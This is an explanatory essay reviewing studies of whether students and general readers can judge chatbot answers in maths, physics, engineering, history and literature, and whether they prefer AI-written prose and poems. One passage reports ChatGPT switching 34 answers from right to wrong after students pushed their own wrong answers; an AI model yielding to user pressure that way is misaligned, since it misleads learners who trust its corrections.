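A failed sum does particular harm to a chatbot's reputation because people find sums easy. Dreyfuss and Raux had 911 participants predict whether ChatGPT would solve particular mathematics problems, and another 222 predict whether a randomly chosen person would. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, though the drop was about half as steep as in the predictions for a person. ChatGPT's actual results were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants also lowered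 their estimate of ChatGPT's performance more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. By the same reasoning, a weak reading of a difficult poem should do little harm to a chatbot's reputation, but these experiments did not include poems.

Experience doesn't always correct these beliefs. In a further experiment, participants gave 60 mathematics tasks, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. At the end, 34% of the 59 participants who had used a human-like AI still chose it for both kinds of task, compared with 15% of the 58 who had used the same AI presented as a "black box". Students who talk to a chatbot as if to a person may be similarly slow to learn that it can be good at one kind of task and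 bad at another.

### Errors that readers don't notice

History answers could also seem better because their errors are harder to notice. A mathematics student often discovers a mistake without looking for it, for example when the result doesn't match the one at the back of the textbook. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time in both subjects, and a student notices half of its errors in mathematics but only a tenth of those in history. She will notice errors in 5% of its mathematics answers and 1% of its history answers, so she will rate its history answers higher even though she has no prejudice about words and numbers.

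Participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* recalled that ChatGPT's mistakes often concerned highly specific or technical topics. ChatGPT may have made more mistakes on those topics, or participants may not have noticed its mistakes on other topics.

Even when readers notice an error in prose, it may put them off less if it looks like one a sensible person could make. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Everyone saw useless answers to the same questions, but one group's answers more closely resembled what a parent had asked for. Afterwards, 49% of that group chose to receive a link to the chatbot instead of some articles, compared with 39% of the other group. A chatbot that can't add 3913 and 92 may therefore put readers off more than one that dates the repeal of the Corn Laws to 1848, a mistake that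 a historian might make.

A real difference in accuracy has the weakest support as an explanation for a difference in ratings between subjects, since even GPT-3.5 had no clear advantage in language on the SAT. Belief has the most direct support, because the Manila professors stated it outright. It is also plausible that students miss more errors in prose, but none of these studies measured this in both kinds of subject. Researchers could separate these last two explanations by asking students for predictions before they read any answers and for ratings afterwards. A difference that comes from belief should already appear in the predictions, whereas errors that students miss in those answers can affect only the ratings. The Manila pupils made only predictions, and even these may reflect errors they had missed before, since about two-thirds of them already used ChatGPT to proofread or revise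 their writing.

### Have students' beliefs kept up?

Surveys published in 2026 do not show whether students' opinions of chatbots have risen as chatbots have improved in mathematics and science. The most relevant survey, by O'Brien and colleagues, questioned physics students at Virginia Tech, nearly all in their first year, before and after a lesson about language models. Before the lesson, 79% of 52 students agreed that these models can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy, and 13% disagreed. A slight majority (54%) thought the models were better at solving problems than the average physics student.

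These students evidently don't think chatbots are hopeless with numbers. But nobody asked them about history or literature, so they may trust chatbots even more there. There is also no comparable survey from 2023 to show whether this has changed.

Their confidence depended partly on how they thought the technology worked. The lesson explained how language models predict text, and the instructors pointed out at times that the models are highly accurate on introductory physics. Afterwards, the share of students who thought the models were better than the average student fell from 54% to 32%. One student reported trusting AI much less and wrote, "I didn't know they were probability machines!" The mathematics professor in Manila had reasoned similarly. Some of the fall may have come from a change in who answered, because fewer students took the second survey and the responses were anonymous.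 Still, 82% of those who took it agreed that the models solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy. Learning how chatbots work therefore seems to have made students doubt how chatbots compare with people more than whether chatbots' answers are right.

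## Can students tell right from wrong answers in mathematics, physics and engineering?

Students can usually spot a wrong answer in a technical subject if they know enough to solve the problem themselves. When they don't, they accept many wrong answers, more than half in some studies. The studies are mostly small, and their questions and methods differ so much that no single percentage describes how well students do.

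### One correct solution among four answers

In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023) asked 102 first- and second-year physics students at the University of Göttingen to rate answers to three mechanics questions, and analysed the ratings of 97 of them. Each question came with four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. Three came from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were all wrong, incomplete or misleading. The researchers wrote the fourth, which was correct.

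Students rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The researchers averaged the ratings for factual correctness, completeness and suitability as a sample solution into an accuracy score, and those for comprehensibility and quality of language into a language score.

The easiest question asked which of two cylinders of equal mass and radius, one solid and one hollow, reaches the bottom of a slope first. The solid one does. Its mass lies closer to the axis, so less of its energy goes into spinning and more into moving downhill. Most of the students had seen this exercise and its solution a few weeks earlier, and they had little trouble picking out the correct answer:

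| Average rating out of 5, rolling cylinders | Accuracy | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| ChatGPT's three answers | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The students thought ChatGPT wrote fairly well but got the physics wrong, so they could judge the writing and the physics separately, at least on a familiar question. One of ChatGPT's answers named the right cylinder for the wrong reason. According to that answer, the solid cylinder rolls faster because it has the larger moment of inertia (resistance to being set spinning). In fact, it has the smaller one, and a larger one would make it roll more slowly. A student who only compared the result with the back of a textbook would have accepted the answer.

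The correct solution also ranked first for the second question, about waves, which asked students to apply something they had recently learned. The third question, which was new to most of them, was about scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water. When somebody stirs the water and takes out the spoon, the scraps gather in the middle. This happens because friction slows the water near the bottom, so it presses outwards less strongly than the water above it. Water therefore flows down at the sides, inwards along the bottom and up in the middle, carrying the scraps to the centre.

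One of ChatGPT's answers attributed the effect to a "natural balancing of the currents", which does not explain it. Students rated the answer's language about as highly as that of the correct solution, and its accuracy only a little lower. The difference in accuracy ratings is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01 in the researchers' own test), although the paper's abstract describes the two as equally good to students. The test statistic implies that about 61% of students would rate the correct solution as more accurate, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%.

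ChatGPT's other two answers to this question fared worse. One attributed the effect to air bubbles sticking to the paper, and the other claimed that paper becomes less dense when it absorbs water. Both make definite claims that a student can find implausible without knowing the right explanation. Dahlkemper and colleagues think the vague answer did well because it contained no false statements and seemed to address the question. A novice may therefore notice a false claim more easily than a missing explanation.

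Students doing homework have a harder task because they usually get only one answer. The Göttingen students saw four answers to each question, including a correct one that could help them find the faults in the others. They may also have recognised the cylinder solution from their exercise class. The ratings don't show how students would judge correct answers from ChatGPT, because none of its answers in the study was correct.

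### Accepting wrong answers in class

Soon after ChatGPT's release, 40 students in an introductory physics class at a public university in the southern United States could win back marks by asking it about multiple-choice exam questions they had got wrong. For each question, they had to say whether they agreed with ChatGPT's answer and why. ChatGPT answered 307 of 362 questions correctly (85%). The students agreed with 295 of the right answers (96%) and 30 of the 55 wrong ones (55%).

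The students could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since 9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 15% of all the answers. But they had far more help than most students get. The instructor had already released the answer key. Even without it, a student whose own exam answer matched ChatGPT's could have worked out that ChatGPT was wrong, because she was only asking about questions she had lost marks on. Some students either didn't use this information or found ChatGPT's explanations more convincing.

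Questioning ChatGPT was no substitute for checking the answer key. Students were told that if ChatGPT disagreed with their original answer, which was always wrong, they should tell it that answer. They could also ask further questions. Students reported that ChatGPT changed its answer 41 times, 34 of them from right to wrong.

Younger pupils did no better. *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (Solyst, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports on two workshops where 26 girls of middle-school age looked at screenshots of five ChatGPT answers, three of them wrong. The girls marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. They marked the wrong answers as correct 59% of the time.

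Only one of the three wrong answers was mathematical, a long multiplication of 32,874 by 34,918. In one workshop 67% of the girls accepted it, and in the other 36% did. In the second group, a few girls noticed something odd in the working and did the multiplication themselves, and others copied them, so the lower figure reflects checking more than better judgement. Several girls had assumed that a computer program couldn't get a calculation wrong, and one found the error "very shocking".

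Both groups could have seen that the answer was wrong without doing the whole multiplication. Solyst and colleagues give ChatGPT's result as 1,147,010, but 30,000 × 30,000 is already 900 million, so this is about a thousand times too small. The last digit is also wrong, because 4 × 8 is 32 and the product must end in 2. Mathematics has many such shortcuts, which make some errors very easy to find for anyone who knows them. There was no similar shortcut for ChatGPT's other two errors, in a list of research papers and in instructions for Google Docs. The girls would have had to search for the papers or try out the instructions, and 55% of them accepted the list and 73% accepted the instructions.

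### Why did one study find 68% and another 7.9%?

Two 2026 studies of engineering students, both with newer models, appear to conflict. In Thota and colleagues' study of digital logic, students labelled a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements on the seven questions that no model solved. In Deutsch and Oca's *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, students accepted only 7.9% of wrong solutions.

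Deutsch and Oca recruited 38 engineering students through flyers and university mailing lists. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism, with an answer and a short explanation from GPT-5.1. The students said whether each answer was correct and how confident they were. Two of the four were wrong:

| GPT-5.1's answer | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
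|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of another 76 (21.1%). They were therefore better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, although the paper says the opposite in places. Overall, 86% of their judgements were correct, close to the 84% that undergraduates in Zhu and colleagues' study achieved on competition problems without any working.

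The questions were probably the most important difference between the two studies. Deutsch and Oca took theirs from standard tests of basic concepts and admitted only students who had taken or were taking a relevant course. Many of these students could presumably answer the questions themselves and compare their answers with the chatbot's. Thota and colleagues' students had also taken the relevant course, but most of the seven questions involved unusual circuits that a student has to trace step by step.

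One circuit, for example, counts 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and then returns to 0. GPT and Claude described it as an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7, and Gemini gave the sequence 0 to 5. All three described a similar textbook circuit instead of the one shown. Students who remember the textbook circuit better than they can trace the one in the diagram will find such an answer convincing, because it matches what they know. In the last two of the ten questions, the correct answer was a textbook circuit. All three models got these right, and students rated their answers highly.

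The way Thota and colleagues counted also makes students look more gullible. Each student compared two models and said whether the first, the second, both or neither had produced the correct answer. A student who was fooled by either of the two therefore counted as accepting a wrong answer. If q is the chance of accepting any one wrong answer, and the two judgements are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is

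1 − (1 − q)²

This equals 68% when q is about 43%. But the two judgements were probably related, since a student who can't trace a circuit may be fooled by both answers, which would put q above 43%.

Some of the accepted answers were also less wrong than others. Two of the seven questions asked for circuits that divide a signal's frequency by five and by six. The models' designs did this but broke the questions' rules for connecting the components, so they counted as wrong under the marking scheme. If every student accepted these designs, the share for the other five questions would be 55%, which corresponds to a q of about 33%. Even this generous estimate is four times Deutsch and Oca's figure.

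Deutsch and Oca's students also had more reason to be suspicious than Thota and colleagues' students. Before seeing any answers, they were asked how confident they were at detecting AI hallucinations (confident but incorrect outputs), a question that would lead anyone to expect some wrong answers. The flyers may also have attracted students particularly interested in AI's mistakes. Thota and colleagues told their students that they were evaluating the models, not the students, which gave them less reason to work through each problem. These students also chose which two models to compare, often based on familiarity or past experience, and may have trusted a favourite more than its answers deserved.

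A rough calculation can separate suspicion from knowledge. Suppose a student knows whether an answer is right in a share k of cases, and accepts a share a of the remaining answers whether or not they are right. She then accepts k + (1 − k)a of the right answers and (1 − k)a of the wrong ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives k, and a follows from either of them. The results for the engineering students and the American physics class are:

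| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | k (knows) | a (accepts when unsure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics class | 96% | 55% | 42% | 93% |
| Engineering students | 79% | 8% | 71% | 27% |

In this model, the engineering students knew more than the physics class and were far less willing to accept an answer when they were unsure. If they had been as willing, they would have accepted 27% of the wrong answers instead of 8%, not far from the generous estimate of 33% for the digital logic students. Real students have degrees of certainty, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they suggest that a survey about AI errors can make students look much better at catching those errors than they would be at home.

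Deutsch and Oca's figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 76 judgements, 6 of which were false acceptances. The true rate for these two questions could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%, and two different questions might have given a very different rate. One question produced 12 of the 16 false rejections. Thota and colleagues had more questions but fewer students, and it is unclear which model they tested, because their text names GPT-5.2 Pro while one table refers to GPT-4.

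The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about engineering students in general. The 7.9% seems to reflect what alert students can do with standard questions, and the 68% what may happen when tracing the problem takes more effort than students are willing or able to spend. Homework includes both kinds of problem, but students are more likely to ask for help with the second kind.

Deutsch and Oca also report that more frequent users of AI made fewer correct judgements (a correlation of −0.36). This figure counts rejected right answers as well as accepted wrong ones, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right answers. It therefore can't show that heavy users believed more errors. Nor does it show that using AI weakens judgement, since students who find the subject difficult may use AI more.

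Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 mechanics questions and 26 questions on electricity and magnetism. They asked each question 100 times and let it reply only with a letter. It was right only 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it gave the same wrong answer all 100 times. A student who asked either question again to check the answer would have become more confident in the wrong one.

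### Faulty help in mathematics

In mathematics, learners notice when feedback is consistently wrong, though they may still like it. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners on an online tutoring platform to four groups and had them all work on twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, another received feedback that was wrong half the time, a third received only wrong feedback, and the fourth received none.

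The more errors the feedback contained, the less accurate learners thought it was. They did better than the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study, who had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, but the tasks aren't equivalent because learners can rate feedback as a whole with only a general sense that something is wrong, while reporting an error requires finding a particular one. The contrast between feedback with no errors and feedback with nothing but errors is also much starker than any a student would meet in practice.

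In a study by Steinbach and colleagues, learners who received only faulty feedback rated it as more useful than the other two groups rated theirs. A learner may consider feedback inaccurate and still find it useful because it made her think. The group learned more than learners without feedback, but also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers suggest that these learners detected the errors and thought harder as a result. But they also state in their summary that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased, which contradicts the comparison between groups, so the finding about usefulness may be unreliable.

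Learners made statistically significant gains from the first test to the second when feedback was always right or always wrong, but not when it was wrong half the time. One possible reason is that learners can dismiss a source that is always wrong, but have to judge every message from one that is sometimes right. A chatbot that makes occasional mistakes also mixes right and wrong answers, though usually with far fewer errors than this feedback had.

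Pupils who can ask for an answer may not judge it at all. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, describes an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, pupils reviewed a topic with their teacher, practised it, and took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, some had a version that had the solutions and gave hints, and the rest had only their books and notes.

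The researchers asked the ordinary version "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Current models are much better at school mathematics, but these error rates make the experiment a useful test of what pupils do when a chatbot is often wrong.

Pupils with the ordinary version still scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, pupils with GPT-4 scored an estimated 0.36 higher than pupils without it on problems it always solved, but about 0.09 lower on problems where it always used a wrong method. If they had recognised the wrong answers and gone back to their own work, they should have done about as well as the others, apart from any time lost. The 0.09 estimate is rough, but it suggests that they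 handed in wrong answers to some problems they could have solved.

The arithmetic errors suggest the same, because they lowered practice scores about as much as errors of method did. High school pupils know arithmetic fairly well, so those who read a solution carefully should have caught a wrong sum more often than a wrong method. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were mostly copying. Their data can't show whether pupils were unable to find the errors or didn't try.

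In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. They hadn't noticed any harm. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how well they had done in the exam did not differ reliably from those of pupils without AI. Pupils who had received hints rated their exam performance higher than pupils without AI rated theirs, but the two groups' scores were about the same.

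So pupils misjudged the chatbot's effect as well as some of its answers. This matters for studies that ask students how helpful a chatbot is, because pupils who finish more problems have an obvious reason to find it helpful but cannot easily see what they failed to learn.

### How much does knowing the subject help?

Knowledge of the particular problem helps students recognise wrong answers more than other knowledge does. Before reading the answers, the Göttingen students estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on each question in an exam. On the questions about cylinders and waves, students who expected more points saw a bigger difference in accuracy between the correct solution and ChatGPT's answers. On the question about the paper scraps, this difference barely varied with the students' estimates.

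This pattern makes sense if few students could explain the paper scraps. A student who expected four points on that question may have been more confident than one who expected two, but no more knowledgeable. The researchers asked students not to solve the questions first, and the students spent only about 45 seconds on their estimates for the two harder ones. Students' confidence in their own judgement is an even weaker guide. Among Deutsch and Oca's engineering students, those who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations did slightly worse at it, though this could be chance (p = 0.07).

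Steinbach and colleagues tested learners' knowledge instead of asking them to estimate it. Learners who knew more at the start were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate. Because this study was larger and used a test, it is better evidence that knowledge improves judgement than the Göttingen estimates are. The researchers did not find that prior knowledge changed the effect of faulty feedback on learning.

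Even specialists can't fully judge the answers to some questions. In *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2024) asked 198 people at Delft University of Technology, nearly all of them academic staff, for three questions each from their own fields: one that would be easy for a bachelor's student, one at master's level and one open research question. The participants then rated the scientific correctness of answers from ChatGPT, which was based on GPT-3.5 at the time, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.8, 3.4 and 3.4, in that order.

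Surprisingly, the ratings were no lower for the research questions than for the master's questions, even though the research questions are harder and have no settled answer. ChatGPT may have given sensible summaries of what researchers know so far. The specialists may also have been unable, like the Göttingen students with the paper scraps, to say exactly what was wrong with an answer that sounded reasonable. Nobody marked the answers independently, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

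Students gain the knowledge they need to judge answers largely by solving problems, which a chatbot makes easy to skip. The Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary GPT-4 knew less at the end of a session than those who had practised without it, and would presumably have been worse at judging its answers on the same topic. The concern has persisted as models have improved. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. Although a more accurate chatbot makes fewer errors, such students also have less reason to learn how to spot them.

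## Can readers judge answers in history and literature?

Students who have done the reading can find many faults in a chatbot's history answers, but there are no good figures for how many errors students notice when they haven't done it. A history student can't check an answer by repeating a calculation, as a physics student can, so what she notices depends on what she has already read. In literature, most research is about whether people like prose and poems written by AI, not whether they can judge a chatbot's answer about a novel.

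### Facts and interpretation

An answer in history or literature can get facts wrong, such as dates, events, quotations and sources. It can also interpret them badly, by misjudging causes, missing the meaning of a passage or emphasising the wrong things.

Suppose a chatbot answering a question about the Corn Laws invents a quotation from Peel, who supposedly told the House of Commons, "A hungry nation cannot wait for its ministers to agree". The remark suits his position in 1846 and sounds plausibly Victorian, so a reader who has not seen the record of his speeches cannot tell it from a genuine quotation. In the long multiplication that ChatGPT got wrong, a reader could have spotted the error from the last digit, which was impossible.

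An interpretation can be poor even when every fact in it is right. Another answer might say, correctly, that the potato crop failed in 1845, that campaigners wanted free trade and that Peel had come to agree with them, and then conclude that many factors played a part. A student who looked up each statement would find no mistake, but she still wouldn't know which factor mattered most or why most of Peel's own party voted against him.

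Answers about literature also combine interpretation with facts that can be checked. *KRISTEVA* (2025), a test of how well language models interpret literary texts, describes aesthetic judgement as a balance between parts with no strictly correct answer and parts where an answer can be demonstrably wrong. For example, readers can disagree about whether Macbeth's "Tomorrow, and tomorrow, and tomorrow" expresses grief or numbness. But if an answer says he speaks the line before he learns of his wife's death, anyone with the play can quickly confirm that it is wrong.

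An answer can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence in it is true. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), raters had to fail an answer if it omitted essential facts or treated an accurate account and a propagandistic one as equally valid.

The emphasis in a factually accurate summary can also affect readers' opinions. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 American adults read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, whose versions were factually accurate. The researchers then asked participants for their opinions on related issues and scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia's summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary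 ones. When the researchers had GPT-4o frame the events politically, the average was 3.67 after the liberal versions and 3.36 after the conservative ones.

These differences are small, and the first doesn't show whether Wikipedia or GPT-4o had the better emphasis. The researchers also didn't test whether readers noticed any slant. But because the facts were right, checking them would not have protected a reader from it.

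### What history students notice

Several historians have had their students criticise chatbot answers in class. In 2023 the American Historical Association (AHA) published an account by Jonathan Jones of James Madison University, who tried this in a course on the abolitionist Frederick Douglass. *Piloting responsible and effective use of generative AI in undergraduate History Teaching* (Clayton, Altink and Wilson, 2025) describes ten second-year seminar groups at the University of York that used Google's Gemini. *Prompting the Past*, by Lajosi, Colsenet and colleagues, describes a first-year European history course in Amsterdam. *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom* (Moses and West, 2025) covers about 45 undergraduates in Edinburgh and eight master's students in Sheffield.

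All these students had help that someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic would lack:

| Course | What students could compare the answer with |
|---|---|
| Douglass course, spring 2023 | Nearly half a semester of classes on Douglass |
| York | Set readings and a tutor-led discussion of the same question |
| Amsterdam | The same readings, which they had already discussed |
| Edinburgh, autumn 2023 | Wider reading and class discussion |
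| Sheffield, spring 2024 | Recommended reading and a partner from another discipline |

With this help, students were good at noticing what the answers left out. The Amsterdam students found no mention of Romani people, Jews or European Muslims, and nothing about the Baltics, the Balkans or Scandinavia. In York, students and staff thought Gemini favoured great events, policies and individuals, as well as certain periods and regions. The Sheffield students found that the answers outlined each topic but missed points made in the recommended reading. Readers can't notice gaps like these if they don't know what an answer should include. Some of the gaps may have been reasonable, since any short answer has to omit most of European history.

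Students also criticised the interpretation in the answers. In York, they found that Gemini struggled to argue which factor mattered most and how the factors were connected, and that it sometimes did not answer the question at all. One Amsterdam student objected that the chatbot made events seem inevitable. The students had just answered the same questions or discussed the same readings, so they could compare the chatbot's interpretation with a better one.

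It is less clear how well students found factual errors. Some of the Edinburgh students listed specific inaccuracies, and Clayton and colleagues report that Gemini's answers sometimes sounded plausible when they were wrong or misleading. Neither account includes a count of the errors. Jones writes that ChatGPT's essay on Douglass contained no invented information, but also that his students described "significant factual errors" in it. The essay may have contained ordinary mistakes, or students may have reported errors because he had asked them to describe one. The one example he gives is not an error. ChatGPT stated that Douglass was born in 1818, and students added that he spent most of his life not knowing his date of birth.

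Only Moses and West say much about what students missed. The Edinburgh essays, on a royal divorce in the early Middle Ages, repeatedly condemned trial by ordeal as superstitious and unfair. A historian would usually try to explain why people at the time accepted it, but many students did not question these moral judgements. Perhaps they overlooked them because they agreed with them.

These exercises can't measure how often students accept false statements. If a class finds six errors in an essay, we can't tell how many it missed unless someone has established the total. Students asked to criticise an essay also look harder for faults than students who want to finish their homework, and may reject correct statements. Teachers took part in the discussions in York and Amsterdam, so it is hard to say which faults the students would have found alone.

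The exercises may still have taught students something. In Sheffield, 80% of those who gave feedback found criticising generative AI's answers useful, though only 20% thought the technology was useful for learning directly about the past. The class had eight students, so these percentages must represent four and one of five respondents.

### Students and lecturers on international politics

Students and lecturers can value different things in the same answers. Song (2025), in *ChatGPT in Political Education*, showed 207 undergraduates in East China ChatGPT's answers to eight questions about cooperation on AI between China and Southeast Asian countries. The students' fields included law, economics and computer science. Five lecturers in international politics read the same answers and discussed them in interviews of about 40 minutes.

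The students were mostly positive, and the word "comprehensive" contributed most to this result. The lecturers thought the answers lacked depth. One called them "rich" but "still shallow", because they listed main points without going into detail. Another said they did not analyse the historical and cultural background.

The two groups disagreed less than this suggests. Lecturers also described the answers as comprehensive and recommended them to the general public and to students of other subjects. Most of these students may have been studying other subjects themselves. The lecturers complained that students specialising in international relations need more. Both groups may have been right, because an answer can cover every main point without analysing any of them.

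Song's method may also exaggerate the students' approval. It scores each response by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive words. In responses about whether ChatGPT could replace professional learning, the most important positive word was "enough". A program that counts single words would score "enough" as positive even in a complaint such as "not deep enough". Nobody tested whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate, so the study can't show that either group misjudged the answers' accuracy.

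### Why is there no error rate for history?

Few controlled studies have measured how well students detect errors in history. In a recent experiment with history texts, Shu and colleagues measured opinions instead. The raters in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, another recent experiment, judged whether answers were accurate, but they received summaries of both the accepted account and the false one, which a student at home would not have.

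A better test would plant errors, as Li and colleagues did in their statistics experiment. Researchers could give students history answers with a known number of wrong dates, invented quotations and omitted causes, mixed with sound answers. Only half the students would have read about the topic. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the success in York and Amsterdam came from the reading. Historians would first have to agree on which omissions count as faults, which is harder than agreeing on a date.

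### Who prefers prose written by AI?

Studies of literature rarely test whether readers can judge an answer about a book. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) comes closer than most, because its participants read poems with help from AI interpretations. But it examines how that help affected their own interpretations and their experience of reading, not whether they could tell a sound interpretation from a poor one.

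There is much more evidence on how people rate AI's own literary writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. One excerpt was by a trained writer and the other was by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Without knowing which was which, readers chose the excerpt they thought was better written and the one they thought was closer to the author's style.

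The researchers report the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that readers favoured AI, and a ratio below 1 means that they favoured the human writers. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the chance that a reader picks the AI excerpt, the ratio is therefore

(p / (1 − p))²

The squaring makes preferences look larger than they are, so the table also gives p:

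| Odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Model trained further, writing quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Model trained further, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The first two rows cover models given instructions and examples, which is closer to how students use a chatbot. Trained readers preferred the human excerpt for writing quality almost three times in four, while general readers mildly preferred the AI excerpt.

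The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For the writing quality of these excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. General readers chose AI slightly more often overall, but one reader's choice did little to predict another's.

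For the last two rows, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of each of 30 authors, and trained readers then favoured AI too. The further training removed habits such as clichés, which had put trained readers off more than general readers. Trained readers therefore did not object to all machine writing. However, they had also written the human excerpts. Nobody judged their own, but people with the same training may share a taste as well as a skill.

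Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied what different readers value. They reanalysed five sets of ratings, in which 101 readers had judged 1,471 short stories and synopses. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they then trained a program to predict from these features which of two texts the reader would prefer.

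The readers fell into two groups, which largely matched their expertise even though the programs had no information about it. Non-experts' preferences depended more on readability, sentence structure and a rich vocabulary. Experts gave more weight to the development of themes, varied rhythm and changes of mood. Literature students fell into both groups.

How often readers preferred AI also varied, from 58% among business students to 23% among literature students and 13% and 2% in two groups of experts. These figures exaggerate the effect of expertise because the groups read different texts. The business students compared AI with average writers, while the experts compared it with an established novelist or with stories from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by giving both of their groups the same kind of excerpts.

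### Poems and their supposed authors

General readers sometimes rate AI's poems well above famous ones. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that Porter and Machery (2024) had described in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. In one part of that experiment, 230 people read ten poems without being told who had written them. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and ChatGPT 3.5 had written the other five in the styles of different poets. Participants rated how good each poem was on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18.

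Ten poems are too few to represent poetry, and Chaucer's English is hard for most modern readers. Other studies have found smaller differences. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026), a study of haiku, found similar ratings for AI and human poems. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Marklová, Vinš and colleagues asked 126 Czech speakers to rate stanzas from published poems and alternatives by GPT-4.5. On average, participants rated the AI stanzas as highly as the human ones or higher.

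Porter and Machery's participants and the Czech readers also guessed whether a person or an AI had written each text. The first group was right 47% of the time and the second 46%, slightly worse than chance. Czech readers with a literary background did no better than the others.

In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, each extra point that participants gave a poem for quality made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human had written it. This helped to mislead them, because they gave AI's poems higher ratings. They attributed 61% of AI's poems to a human, compared with 55% of the poems that humans had written.

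### Misled by polish, or looking for something else?

General readers may be misled by writing that is easy to read. Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts find AI's poems easier to understand than human ones, and misread the complexity of human poems as incoherence. The agreement among trained readers also suggests that they respond to something in the text that general readers overlook.

Close attention may make such differences easier to see. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), 15 readers compared professional and AI translations of the openings of 15 novels. They could not reliably identify the AI versions, and their preference for the human ones was clear only when they read closely. Each book had only two readers, so this is weak evidence that first impressions miss these differences.

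The alternative is that general readers want different things from a text than experts do, and are entitled to. Marco and colleagues' results fit this view, because non-experts' preferences followed a pattern and were not simply careless versions of the experts'. Readers who want a poem to be clear are not mistaken to prefer a clear one. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, evidently disagrees with the participants about the poems' merit, but that doesn't show they were wrong about what they enjoyed.

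Clear writing can also have practical benefits. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generating the Past* that people remembered more facts from GPT-4o's history summaries than from an expert blog post or Wikipedia. In the first of two experiments, they had told GPT-4o to include the facts they would test. The blog post also contained those facts, but GPT-4o may have made them more prominent. Even so, a student who prefers such a summary may have good reason to.

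The evidence supports both explanations, but for different judgements. People made factual mistakes when they guessed who wrote a poem, partly because they relied on how much they liked it. Their preference for AI's prose shows only a difference in taste, because Chakrabarty and colleagues asked which excerpt was better written, and nobody could use an archive or experiment to prove a general reader wrong about that.

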